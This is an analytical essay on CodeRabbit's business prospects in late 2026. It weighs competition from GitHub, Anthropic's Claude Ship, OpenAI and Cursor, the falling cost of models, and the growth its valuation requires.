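Competition would probably pass more of the savings from cheaper reviews on to customers, who stand to gain most in the long run. A new company needs a lot of money to give away reviews that cost 60 cents each to run, but much less if they cost 5 cents. At that cost, some teams will write their own instructions and have a model review each change. Sacra lists such competition among CodeRabbit's risks, since customers may stop paying premium prices once every tool includes basic AI review.

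Cheaper models are usually older or smaller. A benchmark's pass mark stays the same from year to year, but buyers of code review want to catch faults that last year's models missed. If rivals move to the newest model every few months, CodeRabbit will have to do the same, and its bill for models won't fall nearly as fast as Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in a better position than CodeRabbit whether prices rise or fall. CodeRabbit pays list price or a discounted rate for their models, and either one includes their profit. When Anthropic reviews code with its own model, it pays only for the computing. It could charge customers what CodeRabbit pays for the model and still make money.

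### The rivals in December 2026

GitHub, which stores much of the code CodeRabbit reviews, sells the most widely available alternative. Sacra's *CodeRabbit vs. GitHub* reports that GitHub includes AI review in subscriptions that more than 4 million organisations already buy. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, comments on pull requests and suggests fixes, but its comments don't count as approvals, according to Sacra's *CodeRabbit Solves PR Review Bottleneck*. GitLab sells a similar reviewer to its own hosting customers.

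Developers find and install CodeRabbit through GitHub's marketplace, and it can read and comment on pull requests only as long as GitHub lets outside software do so. Sacra warns that hosting services could favour their own review tools or restrict access for others. Shutting out a tool with more than 100,000 users would annoy many of GitHub's customers, so GitHub seems more likely to favour Copilot in small ways, such as turning its reviews on by default.

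Anthropic has moved furthest into CodeRabbit's business. When it launched Code Review in March, it said the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". On 23 November it released Claude Ship, which can approve them. Claude Ship combines Code Review, now generally available, with two agents still in beta. PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and acts on reviewers' comments. Claude Approvals reads a policy in the team's repository, approves the routine changes it allows, and leaves the others for the people it names.

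CodeRabbit's Autofix and automatic approvals do much the same work. CodeRabbit released its approval rules only weeks before Anthropic released its own, so neither company had much time to learn from the other's customers.

Anthropic recommends that teams start Claude Approvals in observe mode, in which it posts its decisions without approving anything. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* advises turning on enforcement once those decisions match the reviewers' own. This comparison shows a team how often Claude agrees with its reviewers, but not how many faults both miss.

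As evidence that the system works, Anthropic reports that the Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. Anthropic says Claude's review was one layer of a broader process, and the team may also have been writing code with better models by September, so the improvement can't be attributed to the product alone.

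Anthropic is also offering eligible Enterprise organisations at least $10,000 in credits to try it, which they have to use within 30 days. At the launch prices, $10,000 would buy 400 to 667 reviews, about what the ten-person team needs for a month or so of heavy agent use. For a large company, that is only enough for a trial.

Claude Ship has gaps that CodeRabbit can exploit. Anthropic sells it only on its Team and Enterprise plans, and both Anthropic's instructions and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describe it as a product for pull requests on GitHub. CodeRabbit also works with GitLab, Azure DevOps and Bitbucket. PR Steward can also act on comments from other companies' reviewers, so a customer could use CodeRabbit to find faults and Claude to fix them.

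OpenAI competes with CodeRabbit through Codex. Sacra says Codex and Google's Gemini tools are both moving from writing code into reviewing it and analysing its security. Like Anthropic, OpenAI both supplies CodeRabbit and competes with it.

Cursor, an AI code editor, entered code review by acquiring Graphite, the company whose disappointing experiments with GPT-4 made TechCrunch doubt CodeRabbit in 2024. Sacra estimated Cursor's annualised revenue at $2 billion in February 2026, 20 times what CodeRabbit reported in November. Graphite built its product around stacked pull requests, in which the author splits a large feature into a series of small changes that a colleague can review one at a time. Gill told Hoffman that this suited people but not agents, which build a whole feature at once and divide it badly when asked. He also said Graphite sold itself partly because CodeRabbit had the better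 product, though he is not a neutral judge of that. CodeRabbit took the opposite approach with Change Stack, which divides up the change for the reviewer so that the author doesn't have to.

Independent review companies are much smaller. The Next Web reports that Qodo raised a $70 million Series B, that Greptile raised money at a $180 million valuation and that CodeAnt AI closed a $2 million seed round. Greptile beat CodeRabbit on Martian's benchmark in July, although its last reported valuation was less than an eighth of CodeRabbit's. Investors were probably paying for CodeRabbit's customers and how quickly it adds them, since they can't have been paying mainly for accuracy. A rival with equally good software can compete for both current and new customers.

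Companies from neighbouring fields are also moving into this business. Gill said that the issue tracker Linear is adding code review. Security firms such as Snyk already scan code and increasingly offer to repair it. According to VibeTested, Entire, a startup founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, replaces the pull request with its own format, in which review agents score each batch of changes as it arrives. If developers widely adopted Entire's format, CodeRabbit would have to rebuild part of its product around it.

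### Free reviews and the cost of leaving

A company that already pays for Copilot or Claude has a code reviewer, so it will judge CodeRabbit's price by what CodeRabbit adds to that reviewer.

Suppose a company has 1,000 developers and would pay CodeRabbit $48 a month for each, or $576,000 a year. Suppose too that CodeRabbit would catch 600 serious faults a year and the reviewer included with Copilot would catch 500. If the company had no other reviewer, it would pay CodeRabbit $960 per fault, which is cheap for most businesses. But if it can get Copilot's reviews at no extra charge, replacing them with CodeRabbit's means paying $576,000 to catch 100 more faults, or $5,760 each. A bank might still pay that, but a company whose software displays an office lunch menu would not.

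Paying for CodeRabbit is easier to justify if a company keeps both reviewers, because they will catch some different faults. It would be harder to justify in a year when managers were trying to cut spending on AI. The Next Web cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI coding will cost more than developers by 2028, and points out that a separate reviewer adds to the bill.

Gill answers that many companies buy the best product for each job. He told Hoffman that Amazon offers its cloud customers a tool for monitoring their systems, yet Datadog became very successful selling a separate one. He accepts that some finance chiefs with a big Microsoft contract will buy everything from Microsoft. He also says competition from GitHub over two years hasn't slowed CodeRabbit's growth.

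CodeRabbit's revenue supports his last point. Its ARR rose more than sixfold in the 14 months to November while GitHub was selling its own reviewer to the same developers. This is the best evidence that a separate company can survive bundling. But Claude Ship was less than two weeks old in early December, so investors can't yet tell from CodeRabbit's results how the company will do against a coding agent that reviews, repairs and approves.

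The comparison with Datadog is also incomplete because Datadog could rent ordinary computers from Amazon and do the difficult work itself. CodeRabbit does some of its own difficult work, such as gathering information from the rest of the repository, but it buys most of the reasoning from companies that want the same customers.

Customers have some reasons to stay with CodeRabbit. They can change coding agents without changing reviewers, and CodeRabbit stores a record of their developers' corrections. A team that left would lose that record and get old false alarms again.

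It is hard to tell how much that is worth, because a new reviewer could recover much of it. Developers make many of their corrections in replies on the pull request, which stay in the hosting service after a team stops using CodeRabbit. The team's written rules are in its own repository, in files that several companies' tools can read. Sacra notes that CodeRabbit takes two clicks to install, which has helped it grow, but rivals can be nearly as easy to add. A doubtful customer can run two reviewers on the same pull requests for a month and cancel the one whose comments developers ignore.

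CodeRabbit also keeps what it learns from reviewing open-source code. Gill claims that its reviews give the industry's best performance for the price, though no independent test has compared reviewers on price. If he is right, the advantage could last as long as CodeRabbit has access to more reviews than its rivals do, but GitHub has access to every public pull request on its service, including those CodeRabbit has commented on.

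### The $3.04 billion market

The research firm 360iResearch estimates the global market for code review services at about $3.04 billion in 2026, rising to $4.79 billion by 2032. The Next Web called the estimate awkward for CodeRabbit's investors. The company's valuation is about half of the 2026 figure, and The Next Web concluded that the valuation can work only if code review "stops being a developer tool and becomes infrastructure".

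The comparison mixes what customers spend in one year, $3.04 billion, with the price of owning a company for as long as it lasts, $1.5 billion. If a town spends $1 million a year on bread, a bakery there that sells for $500,000 doesn't necessarily supply half the town's bread. It might supply a tenth and be worth the price because it will go on doing so for decades.

The right comparison is between sales and sales:

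$100 million / $3,040 million = 3.3%

A company with about 3% of a market has plenty of room to grow, so the objection fails as The Next Web put it.

The market estimate is doubtful. Its forecast growth rate of about 8% a year looks far too low when CodeRabbit alone went from $15 million to $100 million in 14 months. Cursor's estimated revenue was equal to two thirds of the supposed market for review. Such estimates also leave out most spending on code review, because it goes to salaries. Gill told Hoffman that senior engineers in particular used to spend 20% to 25% of their time on reviews. For someone who earns $200,000 a year, that time costs at least $40,000, while a year of CodeRabbit's most expensive listed plan costs $864.

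That comparison favours CodeRabbit only if the software saves the engineer time, and the research on merge times is mixed. But a tool that saved even an hour a month would pay for itself at that salary.

CodeRabbit can also sell into the security market. Sacra's *CodeRabbit Expands Into AppSec Platform* reports that Snyk, which puts security scans into developers' everyday tools, reached about $300 million in annual recurring revenue by October 2024, roughly a third of it from the product that scans customers' own code. CodeRabbit's Deep Scans compete for that money against companies with longer experience in security and established relationships with buyers.

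### What the price requires

The valuation depends on growth, and how much growth it requires depends on how buyers value software companies later. Few companies keep a multiple of 15 or more once their growth slows. The table shows the ARR CodeRabbit would need in five years to be worth what investors paid, or three times as much. The last column gives the average yearly growth, from $100 million, that would triple the valuation. Issuing new shares would raise these requirements.

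| Valuation as a multiple of ARR | ARR for $1.5 billion | ARR for $4.5 billion | Yearly growth to reach $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $100 million | $300 million | 25% |
| 10 | $150 million | $450 million | 35% |
| 6 | $250 million | $750 million | 50% |

Growth of 35% sounds modest for a company that has just grown more than fivefold in a year. It would take CodeRabbit to $450 million, or about a tenth of the code review market that 360iResearch expects by then. If the November figure is right, investors who bought in August now need much less future growth than they did when they signed.

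Which row of the table is likely to apply depends on how fast CodeRabbit grows, though. Buyers pay 15 times ARR for fast-growing companies and six times for slower ones. If competition from GitHub and Anthropic slowed CodeRabbit's growth, its multiple would also fall, and it would need the fastest growth in the table when it was least able to achieve it.

Other companies in the field are still rising in value. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges* that Blacksmith, the code-testing company valued at $550 million in the week of CodeRabbit's round, reached $1 billion in October. That makes it easier for CodeRabbit to raise more money on good terms. It also suggests that these valuations depend heavily on investors' enthusiasm for anything that helps companies cope with AI-written code, and that enthusiasm could fade before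 2031.

The strongest argument against the investment is that CodeRabbit has to grow for years while competing with its own suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic decide what CodeRabbit pays for models, and can give their own review tools a new model before anyone else has it. Developers already work in Codex and Claude Code all day. Both companies can also afford to keep prices low for a long time. Gill told Hoffman that they were subsidising their $100 and $200 monthly plans for coding agents, and nothing prevents them from doing the same for review.

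CodeRabbit has some protection because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other. If one raised its prices or held back a model, CodeRabbit could send more work to the other. For simpler jobs, it can also use models that anyone can download and adapt, like the one from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic also earn money from the reviews CodeRabbit runs on their models.

This protects CodeRabbit more from losing access to models than from being undercut on price. CodeRabbit needs OpenAI and Anthropic to keep selling it models at a reasonable price, which they probably will. It also needs customers to keep paying for a separate reviewer when the one that comes with their coding agent is nearly as good. The renewal rate among customers who also have Copilot, Codex or Claude would show whether they do. ARR can't, because fast growth in new subscriptions hides a lot of cancellations. A company with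 $100 million in ARR that loses a fifth of it every year has to sell $20 million in new subscriptions before it grows.

CodeRabbit's investors could also profit by selling the company, as Graphite's owners did. GitHub, Datadog or the maker of a coding agent might pay well for 17,000 customers and a product that already works with other companies' tools. Customers who chose CodeRabbit because it was separate from their coding agent would then have to consider who had bought it, and perhaps look for another reviewer.
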